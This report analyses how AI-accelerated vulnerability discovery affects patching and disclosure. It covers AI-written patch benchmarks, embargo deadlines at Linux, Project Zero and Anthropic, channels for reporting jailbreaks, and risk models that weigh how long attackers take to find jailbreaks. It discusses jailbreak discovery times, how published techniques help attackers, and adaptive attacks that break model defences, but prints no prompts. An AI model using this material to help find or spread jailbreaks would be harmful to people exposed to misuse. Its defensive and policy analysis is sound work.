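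The best public record of the first stage is Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws. A mailing-list post archived at Openwall (2026) gives the dashboard's figures for 22 May as 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Between those dates, Anthropic sent more than six reports for every patch it learned of, and the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

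These numbers are higher than the actual backlog of dangerous flaws. Many of the reports are recent, and 3,225 of them went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers also choose not to fix some real bugs. But Anthropic said in May that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them.

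Some projects repair a vulnerability in their development code but never copy the repair into the version people use, Orca Security researcher Roi Nisimi said in an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. The development code is public, so an attacker can read the repair and learn about the flaw. Nisimi said that automated scans had found thousands of these gaps. He attributed most of them to small teams that copy fixes by hand and sometimes forget.

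### Patches written by AI

AI models can also write patches for a few dollars each. If they cut the repair time from 43 days to 2, they would undo most of the damage that faster search does in the example. But the patches have to work, and two studies from 2026 found that many don't.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) tested how well 11 AI agents could patch 213 vulnerabilities from 32 real projects written in C or C++. For each vulnerability, the agent received the code and an input that made the program crash. Many earlier tests counted a patch as successful if that input no longer caused a crash. *PatchBench* also tried related inputs that triggered the same flaw, and checked that the program still behaved correctly on harmless inputs.

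| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Also keeps the program working correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

The AI agents' most common mistake was to fix the symptom of a flaw instead of its cause. In mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, the compiler packed some data wrongly, and the program crashed later when another component read it. The developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash happened, which left other components reading the same bad data. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the best agent's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and 67 of the tasks were not solved by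 any agent.

Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose cause was not at the point where the program crashed, so the agents would probably do better on a typical sample. They also altered the code so that agents could not simply recall the original fix. On an older benchmark without this precaution, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own.

Results were worse in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), which reports on 6,080 patches that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six severe vulnerabilities. Only 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without causing other problems. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. The share of clean fixes was 31% when the models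 got only correct information about the flaw, and 15% when they got wrong information about its cause or how to fix it.

In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, says they picked vulnerabilities less than two months old so that the models would not have seen the fixes in training. All six vulnerabilities needed changes in several places, which makes them harder to fix than most. Success varied widely among them, so six are too few for a reliable average. After publication, critics told 1Password that its cost limits and default settings might have limited the models' performance.

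Even a mediocre success rate would be useful if someone could pick out the good patches. An attempt cost $2.11 with one model and $2.81 with the other. If every attempt had the average 26% chance of success, a clean fix would take about four attempts and cost around $10. But that doesn't include confirming that a patch closes the flaw completely and keeps the program's intended behaviour. Shen and colleagues checked this by comparing each patched program with one they had already repaired correctly, which a maintainer facing a new flaw wouldn't have.

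The race formula gives a rough estimate of how much bad patches help attackers. Suppose AI cuts the repair time to 2 days, but 18% of patches leave the flaw open, as with the best agent in *PatchBench*, and nobody notices. If attackers and defenders both search quickly, attackers find the flaw before it is really fixed about 42% of the time, compared with 29% if every patch worked. That is still well below the 77% for sound repairs that take 43 days. About two-thirds of the quick patches would have to fail before they did worse than those slower repairs. However, the calculation ignores any new flaws or broken features that the patches introduce, and better patches don't shorten the weeks that organisations take to install them.

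### Known and unfixed

Sistany argues that most unrepaired flaws used to be ones that nobody had found, but automated search turns many of them into flaws that the vendor has found, rated and decided to ship anyway. Sistany therefore proposes measuring "release coverage", the share of known flaws that a vendor fixes before a release. A vendor that knows of 200 flaws and fixes 150 has 75% coverage and ships the other 50 to customers.

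No vendor publishes how many known flaws it ships, so Sistany's central claim, that vendors are shipping more of them, is inferred rather than measured. The main evidence is Verizon's finding that organisations fixed a smaller share of known-exploited vulnerabilities, but that finding concerns the customers who install patches. Sistany acknowledges this gap and argues that vendors have even less reason to hurry over flaws that no outsider knows about.

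Sistany also argues that AI-written patches won't solve the problem, because writing the patch is seldom the slow part. Engineers still have to work out what else the patch might break, adapt it to older versions, fit it into a release schedule and get customers to upgrade. This is plausible, but Sistany knows of no published breakdown of repair costs that would confirm it.

Design flaws are also likely to be overrepresented among the flaws that go unrepaired. Teams fix easy problems first, and the hard ones tend to be mistakes in a system's design, such as a component that accepts information without the checks it needs. Many other components may depend on such a mistake, which makes it both hard to correct and useful to an attacker. Suppose a team finds 80 simple flaws and 20 design flaws, and fixes 90% of the simple ones but only 20% of the others. Of the 24 that remain, 16 are design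 flaws, so their share has risen from a fifth to two-thirds.

Nobody has measured this bias in real backlogs, and Sistany gives the counterexample of a memory error in code that reads files from the internet, which is often easy to fix and very valuable to attackers. In the patching studies, AI agents often repaired the place where a program crashed and missed a cause elsewhere, which is some indirect evidence for the bias. Sistany expects better repair tools to make it stronger. In the example, a tool that fixed all but two of the simple flaws would leave 18 flaws, 16 of them in the design. Design flaws would make up a larger share of the total, but customers would be safer because there would be six fewer simple flaws and no more design flaws than before.

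A vendor's list of unrepaired flaws is itself a target. An attacker who steals the source code still has to search it, whereas the list gives the location and severity of each flaw. A single theft would end the obscurity of every flaw on the list. Sistany says such lists often sit in an ordinary issue tracker with no special protection, but cites no theft and no survey of how companies store them. The reasoning is sound even without that evidence. If a vendor records a flaw but never repairs it, attackers can still find the flaw themselves, and they can now also learn of it by stealing the list. The vendor can still use what it knows to limit the damage, for example by switching off the affected feature.

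In June 2026 CISA gave US federal agencies new rules for choosing which vulnerabilities to fix first when they can't fix them all. The criteria are whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to have used the vulnerability, whether they could automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. According to Sistany, agencies have three days to fix a vulnerability that meets all four criteria, but can leave the least urgent ones until the system's next major upgrade.

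Sistany supports ranking flaws but objects that the first three criteria are proxies for the chance that someone else will find the flaw, and that people chose them when such discoveries were rare. The objection is stronger for a vendor's private backlog than for the agencies, which mostly deal with published vulnerabilities that attackers don't need to discover. A vendor that used the same criteria to delay repairing an unpublished flaw would be relying on the flaw staying obscure.

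### What Project Glasswing changed

For some months in 2026, members of Project Glasswing had access to Mythos Preview, which put them in roughly the situation described in the third row of the table, where only the defenders have faster search. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) estimates the effect from public vulnerability records. It compares disclosures by 13 large US members, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with those by 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. The data cover the six months before and the six months after the launch in April. If the two groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth among the members is due to Mythos Preview.

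The members' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of the Chinese firms, with about 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm per month on top of an earlier average of 29. High-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as those that a crash or a test input reveals, so the model was not finding only flaws that are easy to confirm.

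Repair did not slow down for the flaws that Mosk could observe. The estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% in how long vendors took to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers. Linux distributors also passed on fixes for the members' vulnerabilities as quickly as before, in a median of one day.

But a flaw enters these records only after the firm discloses it, usually with a fix, so a long queue of unrepaired flaws would not show up in the study. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month or so, while disclosures rose by an estimated 470 or so a month across all 13 firms. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the larger one includes other partners and open-source software, but most of the discoveries had not been published. Mosk accepts that repair may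 be the bottleneck there.

The share of the members' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. Attackers exploited about as many vulnerabilities as before, while the members published many more that attackers had not used. Mosk also found no measurable change in the number exploited when comparing the members with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Fixing the unused vulnerabilities may prevent later attacks, but six months is too short to tell, because attackers had probably prepared most of the exploits they used in that time before the launch. Attackers exploited only about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month across all the members, so Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

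Another weakness is the comparison group, because Chinese firms are smaller on average, publish under different rules and have their own AI tools. The members' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms, and that estimate is less certain. The estimate also stops in May, before Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, and the members' disclosures kept rising after that. Both comparisons show an increase, but its size depends a good deal on which one is used.

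Outside researchers also changed where they searched. Among those who had worked only on the members' code, reports about other vendors' software rose roughly 2.5-fold, while reports about the members' code fell by 57%. Part of the decline may have begun earlier. The shift fits Park and Park's idea that hackers avoid crowded systems. It brought some of the benefit to firms without the model, but also gave them more reports to deal with.

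### Repairing AI systems

The developer of a hosted AI model can skip the slow second stage of repair, in which users install the fix. Once the developer updates the filter on its own servers, every user has the new version. After the US government's directive in June, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 and had the model back in service in under three weeks.

Using filters to block more jailbreaks also causes more false alarms. Suppose a service gets ten million coding requests a day, including 1,000 attempts at misuse. A new filter that blocks 99% of the misuse and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other requests would stop 990 dangerous requests and interrupt about 50,000 harmless ones. A software patch can also break something, but a good one avoids this, whereas a filter will make some errors because it can only estimate what each user intends. The developer can loosen the filter to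 reduce false alarms, but more jailbreaks will then get through.

A filter that blocks one jailbreak may miss others like it. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak reported in GPT-5.6, for example, but the UK AI Security Institute kept finding more. Suppose a model has twenty jailbreaks, and an attacker would need 200 hours on average to find any particular one. The attacker would then find one of the twenty in about 10 hours on average. Fixing one jailbreak raises that average only to about 10.5 hours, and the developer would have to fix half of them to double it. So a developer that fixes every reported jailbreak within a day can still fall behind attackers, unless each fix covers a whole family of attacks. Ordinary programs also contain many flaws, but a programmer can sometimes remove a whole class of them permanently, for instance by rewriting code in a language that prevents memory errors.

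Whether an open-weight model gets repaired depends on who is running it. A company that offers the model to customers can install a corrected version or put a filter in front of it, though it may be as slow as the organisations in Verizon's data. An attacker with a copy has no reason to do either, so for that copy the repair time in the race formula is infinite and the chance that attackers eventually find the flaw is 100%, however early the defenders find it. Obscurity can still delay them. At the slow search rate, attackers have about a 10% chance of finding a given flaw within a year of the model's release, but at the fast rate they are almost certain to. They may not need to find one, since anyone with the weights can cheaply train away the model's refusals. The developer's main chance to repair an open-weight model is therefore before releasing it.

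## When to publish a flaw

The formula for the race between attackers and defenders assumes that the defenders' work gives attackers no clues. In practice, it often gives them some, because the vendor must know about a flaw to fix it, and users must know about the fix to install it. Anyone who finds a flaw in someone else's system must therefore decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail.

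### Silence, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw and tells nobody leaves it in place and relies on no one else finding it. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, so users and attackers learn of the flaw at the same time. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay, called an embargo.

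The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between since 1988. It accepts reports, works with every affected vendor on a fix and then publishes an advisory (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*), so no single vendor can suppress a report indefinitely.

Some researchers lost patience with private reporting because vendors were slow. In the 1990s they set up public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where they posted flaws and sometimes instructions for exploiting them. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) reviews the dispute that followed. Arora and colleagues found that immediate publication made vendors more likely to release a patch, and to release it sooner, but also increased attacks. In a separate mathematical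 model, they found that vendors without a deadline take too long, and that neither immediate publication nor permanent silence is best. CERT/CC gave vendors 45 days, with extensions for difficult repairs.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, often fix a bug in the public code straight away without mentioning that it affects security, as the blogger jefftk explains in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026). This approach also relies on obscurity, because it works only if attackers overlook one change among many.

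### Rescorla's case for silence

In 2004, Eric Rescorla questioned in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* whether users benefit when honest researchers look for flaws. Publishing a fix for a flaw that attackers would never have found reveals it to them, and they can then attack everyone who hasn't installed the fix.

The argument compares two costs. C_pub is the damage from attacks after publication. C_priv is the damage from attacks by a small group that finds the flaw before the public knows of it. A researcher who publishes a flaw along with a fix causes a cost of C_pub. Silence costs nothing if nobody else ever finds the flaw, but it costs C_priv + C_pub if an attacker does, because the flaw eventually becomes public anyway. If the probability of that is p, publishing costs less on average only when

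p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose attacks after publication would do $10 million of damage and private attacks would do $2 million. Publishing then reduces expected damage only if p is above 10/12, or 83%. Rescorla expected private attacks to do less damage because security researchers would probably notice large-scale use of an unknown flaw quickly.

Rescorla also argued that a second person was unlikely to find the same flaw. The available records did not show that researchers were running out of flaws. If a program has very many flaws and people find them in random order, two people will rarely find the same one, and removing a few hardly makes the program safer.

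Critics disputed both parts of this argument. Thor Lancelot Simon, citing a lot of experience, wrote on a mailing list that the bugs different people find are strongly correlated. Rescorla replied that the rate of rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. Ozment later found that more than one party had discovered 14 of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's security bulletins, nearly 8% of the total. Ozment also collected better data on the supply of vulnerabilities by dating each one in version 2.2 of the OpenBSD operating system. Two statistical models that fitted the data indicated that the supply was running down, although Ozment accepted that other models might fit without showing this. A larger study a year later found a slower decline that began later.

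RAND's later estimate of 5.7% a year gave Rescorla some support. RAND also found that a zero-day stays private for 6.9 years on average, and suggested that disclosing one might offer only modest protection, according to a press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint. The rate also matters to governments. *Taking Stock* notes that their decision whether to disclose a flaw depends partly on how likely others are to find and misuse it.

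Rescorla's p is the chance that someone else finds the flaw during the whole time that people use the software. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 5.7%, p is about 25% over five years, and publishing is better only if private attacks would do about three times as much damage as public ones. If the yearly chance is 90%, rediscovery within five years is almost certain, and publishing is better if private attacks would do almost any damage. The formula therefore favours silence when flaws are hard to find and publication when they are easy to find. It somewhat overstates the case for publication at both rates, because it counts everyone who rediscovers a flaw as an attacker.

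### What an embargo risks

Publishing eventually still leaves the question of how long to wait. If the chance of rediscovery within a year is r, and it is spread evenly over time, the chance during an embargo of d days is

1 − (1 − r)^(d/365).

| Chance of rediscovery in a year | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 17% | 43% |

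The first row uses RAND's rate, and the second uses the upper figure from Herr and colleagues. The 90% is hypothetical, but about 13 independent scans in a year would reach it if each had a 16% chance of finding a flaw that another model has found, as in Echo's comparison.

A second finder may also be honest, in which case the vendor just gets a duplicate report. If one in five finders is an attacker, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw during the embargo is only about 11%, compared with a 43% chance that anyone does.

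Even a 43% risk of rediscovery doesn't justify publishing on the first day, because that gives the flaw to every attacker. A shorter deadline helps mainly by making the vendor act sooner. At the 90% rate, the chance of rediscovery before a fix is 40% if the vendor takes 80 days to release it and 15% if it takes 25. But if a 30-day deadline doesn't speed up the slower vendor, the flaw is public for 50 days before a fix exists.

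### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Linux kernel maintainers have gone furthest towards openness. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code and reporting the same flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because the security team has found that several researchers discover such bugs at once, often on the same day. It still tells reporters to withhold the reproducer, the code or input that triggers the bug, and give it to maintainers privately on request. For bugs that aren't public, the team will delay a finished fix by at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

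Both secrecy and quiet fixing failed in one incident that spring. Hyunwoo Kim reported a kernel flaw to a closed list and posted the fix publicly without explaining its importance. Nine hours later, according to jefftk, a second researcher independently reported the same flaw. Somebody else then noticed the public fix, worked out what it was for and published their finding, which ended the embargo.

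Secrecy can also delay a patch, because keeping a flaw private takes work, as Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out in a mailing-list debate among open-source developers. Bachmeyer was replying to someone who argued that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, while publication puts them under pressure and helps attackers. Which consideration matters more depends on the project. A large project may have many people who could help fix a public bug, but a project with a single maintainer gains little from publishing one.

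Several organisations have kept embargoes but shortened them:

| Organisation | Earlier limit | New limit | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux | 90 days | 30 days | August 2026 |
| Project Zero, Google's team of flaw-finders | 90 days, plus 30 after a fix | 90 days in all, then 60, then 30 | November 2026, February 2027 and January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | January 2027 |

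GNOME's reason, according to Coopersmith's *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026), was that most maintainers who fix a bug during the embargo do so within the first 30 days anyway. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the main reason is that flaws are increasingly being rediscovered, and adds that AI can now help write fixes.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains Project Zero's decision in similar terms. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. It will publish at the deadline whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. Vendors warned that an abrupt change would expose users while companies were still speeding up their repairs. They also warned that companies might fix the flaws Project Zero reported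 before worse ones reported by others, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the deadline in stages.

Project Zero gives minor and severe vulnerabilities the same deadline, because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Severity does affect how much harm they can do with it, but this makes a severe flaw more dangerous both to keep secret and to publish unfixed. Doubling both harms in Rescorla's formula leaves the result unchanged. Anthropic's shorter deadline for severe flaws still makes sense, because vendors can't repair everything at once and should start with the worst.

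The two organisations also disagree about what to do once a patch exists. Project Zero no longer waits an extra 30 days to publish the details, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately and withholding the details gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic will normally wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before sharing full technical details. Waiting still helps against attackers who lack the skill or tools to study the patch, but there are fewer such attackers as models improve.

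Deadlines also work only if finders enforce them. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not published some severe flaws it reported more than 90 days ago, which are past its current deadline. It is giving their maintainers another 30 days. Flaws in critical infrastructure or technical standards can get more time, while flaws that attackers are already using have a seven-day limit.

Some companies resist making speed the priority. Writing for the Linux company Red Hat, Fox (2026) says in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that fast AI discovery doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI's plan for handling AI-found flaws lets the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

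### What the law requires

The threat of publication puts pressure on a vendor only when an outsider has found the flaw. The law could put the same pressure on vendors that find flaws themselves, but in the European Union it does so only after an attack. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities, even in products already on the market, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. As Sistany points out, a vendor's own knowledge of a flaw doesn't trigger this duty. A vendor that knowingly ships 50 unrepaired flaws doesn't have to report any of them under the Act until someone exploits one.

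The Act's requirements on handling and repairing vulnerabilities apply from 11 December 2027. Sistany expects them to have limited effect on individual flaws, because they require a vendor to have and follow a repair process, but not to fix a particular flaw before a particular release. Other EU reporting laws, such as the data protection rules, also require a report only after harm or disruption.

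Sistany argues that regulators would need an independent record of what a vendor knew to enforce a duty based on that knowledge. Such a duty could also backfire, since a vendor could avoid it by not looking for flaws. If every vendor had to send the regulator a list of its unrepaired flaws, the regulator's files would be an even better target for thieves than any one company's.

### Reporting a jailbreak

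People who find jailbreaks have fewer places to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for jailbreak reports. Both run bounty programmes that pay for valid reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and the company grades their findings by criteria it doesn't share.

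Other developers may not answer a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper used the address the company gives for such problems but received only an automatic reply. Researchers also take a legal risk, because testing for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage rules, and promises not to sue people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks.

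Anthropic's bounty programme forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, outputs and findings. Neither company's terms clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. The main reason for confidentiality is that criminals could use a jailbreak before the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but argue that agreements with no end date mostly protect the companies' reputations.

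A better argument for some lasting secrecy is that repairs of AI safeguards are seldom complete. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had fixed the earlier ones, so an old prompt may still show an attacker where to start. That is a reason to withhold the prompt, but not to hide from the public that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the repair took.

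Companies also decide for themselves how severe a reported flaw is, and they have a motive to rate it low because they advertise how well their models withstand testing. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and says that the developers listen but dispute severity and don't promise to act on any given finding. FAR.AI isn't neutral, since it would benefit from more outside testing, but the incentive it describes is real. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may ignore reports because they fear a written record would help someone sue them. They cite legal scholars who have warned of this incentive, but no case in which a company did it.

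Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because jailbreaks take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. It relies instead on reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found no way to describe a method and no assurance of a reply. They also argue that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 supports this argument, though OpenAI's repeated repairs of GPT-5.6 are evidence for Google's view. Even if Google is right that jailbreaks are hard to fix, slow repair is a reason for a long embargo, and a developer can't begin any repair without a usable report.

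Google's view was common before 2026. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Most of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them, and only 3 accepted reports of them. By contrast, 9 of the 10 policies that mentioned model extraction accepted reports of it. Model extraction means copying a company's model by querying it, so it threatens the vendor's own property.

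The companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws, including that the model was behaving as expected, that nobody could reproduce the problem reliably, and that it had no clear security impact. Google's policy said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. A jailbreak doesn't break into anyone else's account, which is what most bounty rules are about, but it can harm other people if it gets the user help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

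### Open channels and a clearing house

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. It works much more like software disclosure than Anthropic's other programme does. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference. The type of harm may also explain part of it, since people can patch computers against a published cyberattack but have no similar fix for a published weapon design.

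A researcher can also report a flaw through a third party. In July 2026 academics from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. It is at an early stage and works only if developers respond. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share findings with one another under an information-sharing agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use it.

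They also propose an independent clearing house. It would take reports all year, grade them by one public standard, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would pay the finder a bounty from the developers' contributions, help the finder publish, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

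CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency, the US agencies that assess jailbreaks, also decide when to authorise publication. They could handle classified information about threats. But a spy agency may have its own uses for an unpublished flaw, and researchers outside the United States might prefer to report elsewhere. An independent body would avoid that conflict of interest, but would have a different one if it relied on developers for funding.

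### How much to publish

A finder can publish a flaw's existence, its severity, the general method of attack, or the complete attack. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced within about a week of reporting a flaw which product is affected and when the deadline falls. Willis (2025) explains that many companies build other firms' code into their products, and with early notice they know to expect a fix. Willis didn't expect the notice to help attackers materially, because it contains no technical details. Automated search makes the notice slightly more useful to them, since an attacker who hears that a product has a new flaw can scan it that day. But if the program is large, knowing the product's name narrows the search very little.

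A general description can help much more. In Anthropic's test with logic bugs, giving the model the rule the code should follow nearly doubled the number of bugs it found. A patch can be just as informative. When jefftk showed three models a kernel fix, all three identified it as a security patch. Without the accompanying explanation, one labelled it as certainly a security patch, one as likely and one as unlikely. This was a single informal run with no ordinary changes for comparison, but it suggests that a vendor can't count on a fix going unnoticed. For software, it is safer to assume that publishing the patch or the method gives capable attackers the flaw.

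Outsiders can't read a new filter on a hosted AI model as they can read a software patch, so the developer can fix a flaw without revealing it. A description of the attack technique may still reveal a lot. FAR.AI's expert picked working jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 far more often than random selection did, so knowing roughly what works saves a lot of searching.

CNAS's scale rates a published prompt as more widely available than a published technique, but that difference mostly disappears if a model can write the prompt from a description of the technique. Publishers can test this by giving the draft, under controlled conditions, to a capable model that hasn't seen the attack, and removing details until the model can no longer rebuild the jailbreak. The model's failure would be only weak reassurance, since a later model might succeed.

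When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it is harder to decide when to publish it. If each of four developers has an 80% chance of fixing it within 30 days, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 41%. A finder who publishes after the first fix exposes the other three companies' users, but one who waits for the last may wait indefinitely. Ozment describes a model by Cavusoglu and colleagues in which no disclosure policy can guarantee that every affected vendor releases a patch. If the flaw is in an open-weight model, a finder who waits for every copy to be fixed will never publish.

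Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but allow researchers to publish a general account once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. This works best if every affected developer is told about the jailbreak on the same day and has the same deadline. Outsiders can learn from the account that the flaw existed and how serious it was, but they can't check the repairs without the prompt. A clearing house could keep the prompt, test it and close variants on each company's model after the deadline, and publish the results. However, naming a model that still fails would also show attackers which one to try.

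## Three ways to put search effort into a risk estimate

Suppose an assessor knows that experts took seven hours to jailbreak a model. The assessor still has to decide how much those seven hours should lower the risk estimate. There are three reasonable rules:

- **Worst-case rule:** ignore search effort and assume that every attacker already knows the flaw.
- **Cost rule:** treat search effort as a cost that some attackers won't pay.
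- **Dated rule:** count that cost, but only for attackers with a stated set of tools, and only until a stated date.

DREAD with discoverability fixed at 10 follows the worst-case rule, and Common Criteria follows the cost rule. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale needs the dated rule.

### One example under each rule

Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes 10 minutes on one model and seven hours on another, roughly the times that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded for two real systems. Suppose also that 100 people a year want dangerous help from each model, that anyone who gets it has a 1% chance of causing harm, and that the harm would cost $10 million. If everyone got the help, the expected harm from each model would be $10 million a year.

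Suppose also that the time people will search before giving up is exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 hours. The share still searching after t hours is then e^(−t/2), so 92% search long enough to find the 10-minute jailbreak and 3% search long enough to find the seven-hour one. If someone publishes the jailbreaks, nobody has to search and both shares rise to 100%. A cheap automated tool that finds either jailbreak in five minutes raises both shares to 96%.

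| Rule | Expected harm a year, 10-minute model | Expected harm a year, seven-hour model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost | $9.2 million | $0.3 million |
| Dated, until it expires | $9.2 million | $0.3 million |
| Dated, redone after the tool appears | $9.6 million | $9.6 million |
| Dated, redone after publication | $10 million | $10 million |

An assessor who applies the cost rule only once will still report $0.3 million for the seven-hour model after the tool has made the true figure 32 times higher.

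The estimate also depends heavily on attackers' patience, which nobody has measured. If mean patience were 20 hours instead of 2, 70% of attackers would outlast the seven-hour search. If 5% of attackers have a mean patience of 200 hours and the rest have 2, that 5% will make up more than 60% of those who get through. If they are also the most capable of causing harm, an estimate based on the average attacker will be too low.

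### The case for assuming the flaw is known

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They wanted to learn whether each defence works at all, "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense". They assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that the results would reflect the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the tester.

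The record of these defences is a good argument for the worst-case rule. Most were originally reported to stop nearly every attack, so an assessor who used those results to estimate search effort would have given a lot of credit for protection that failed under a more intensive search.

The rule also needs no data about attackers' patience, and new search tools don't make its estimates obsolete. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it. Its models assume that attackers already have access to the relevant AI capabilities and leave safeguards out. They therefore give an upper limit on the harm, from which an assessor can subtract the harm that safeguards are found to prevent.

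The main objection to a rule that rates every breakable system alike is that it doesn't distinguish a safeguard that costs $58 to break from one that costs $14,000. FAR.AI's prices for jailbreaking leading models varied at least that much. Under this rule, a developer who raises the search time from ten minutes to seven hours gets no credit, even though the change would stop most casual attackers.

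Nasr and colleagues agree that the effort an attack requires can matter. They accept a defence that would take more computing to break than current technology can deliver, as a good cipher does, but not one that a cluster of chips can break in a day. They also consider filters useful because filters block some unsophisticated attackers, which is the benefit that the cost rule tries to measure. One of the 12 defences relied on a hidden check. Attacks got past that defence 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know about the check and 95% of the time when they did, so secrecy provided only a little protection.

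### Search effort as a cost

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out the cost rule in detail. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer and novice attackers who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Novices are defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

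The developer first gives testers a set of harmful requests and records how many they get the model to fulfil over time. Bans would interrupt the testers' search, so the developer leaves their accounts open. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time whenever a tester does something that would trigger one.

The developer then estimates the annual risk:

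R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

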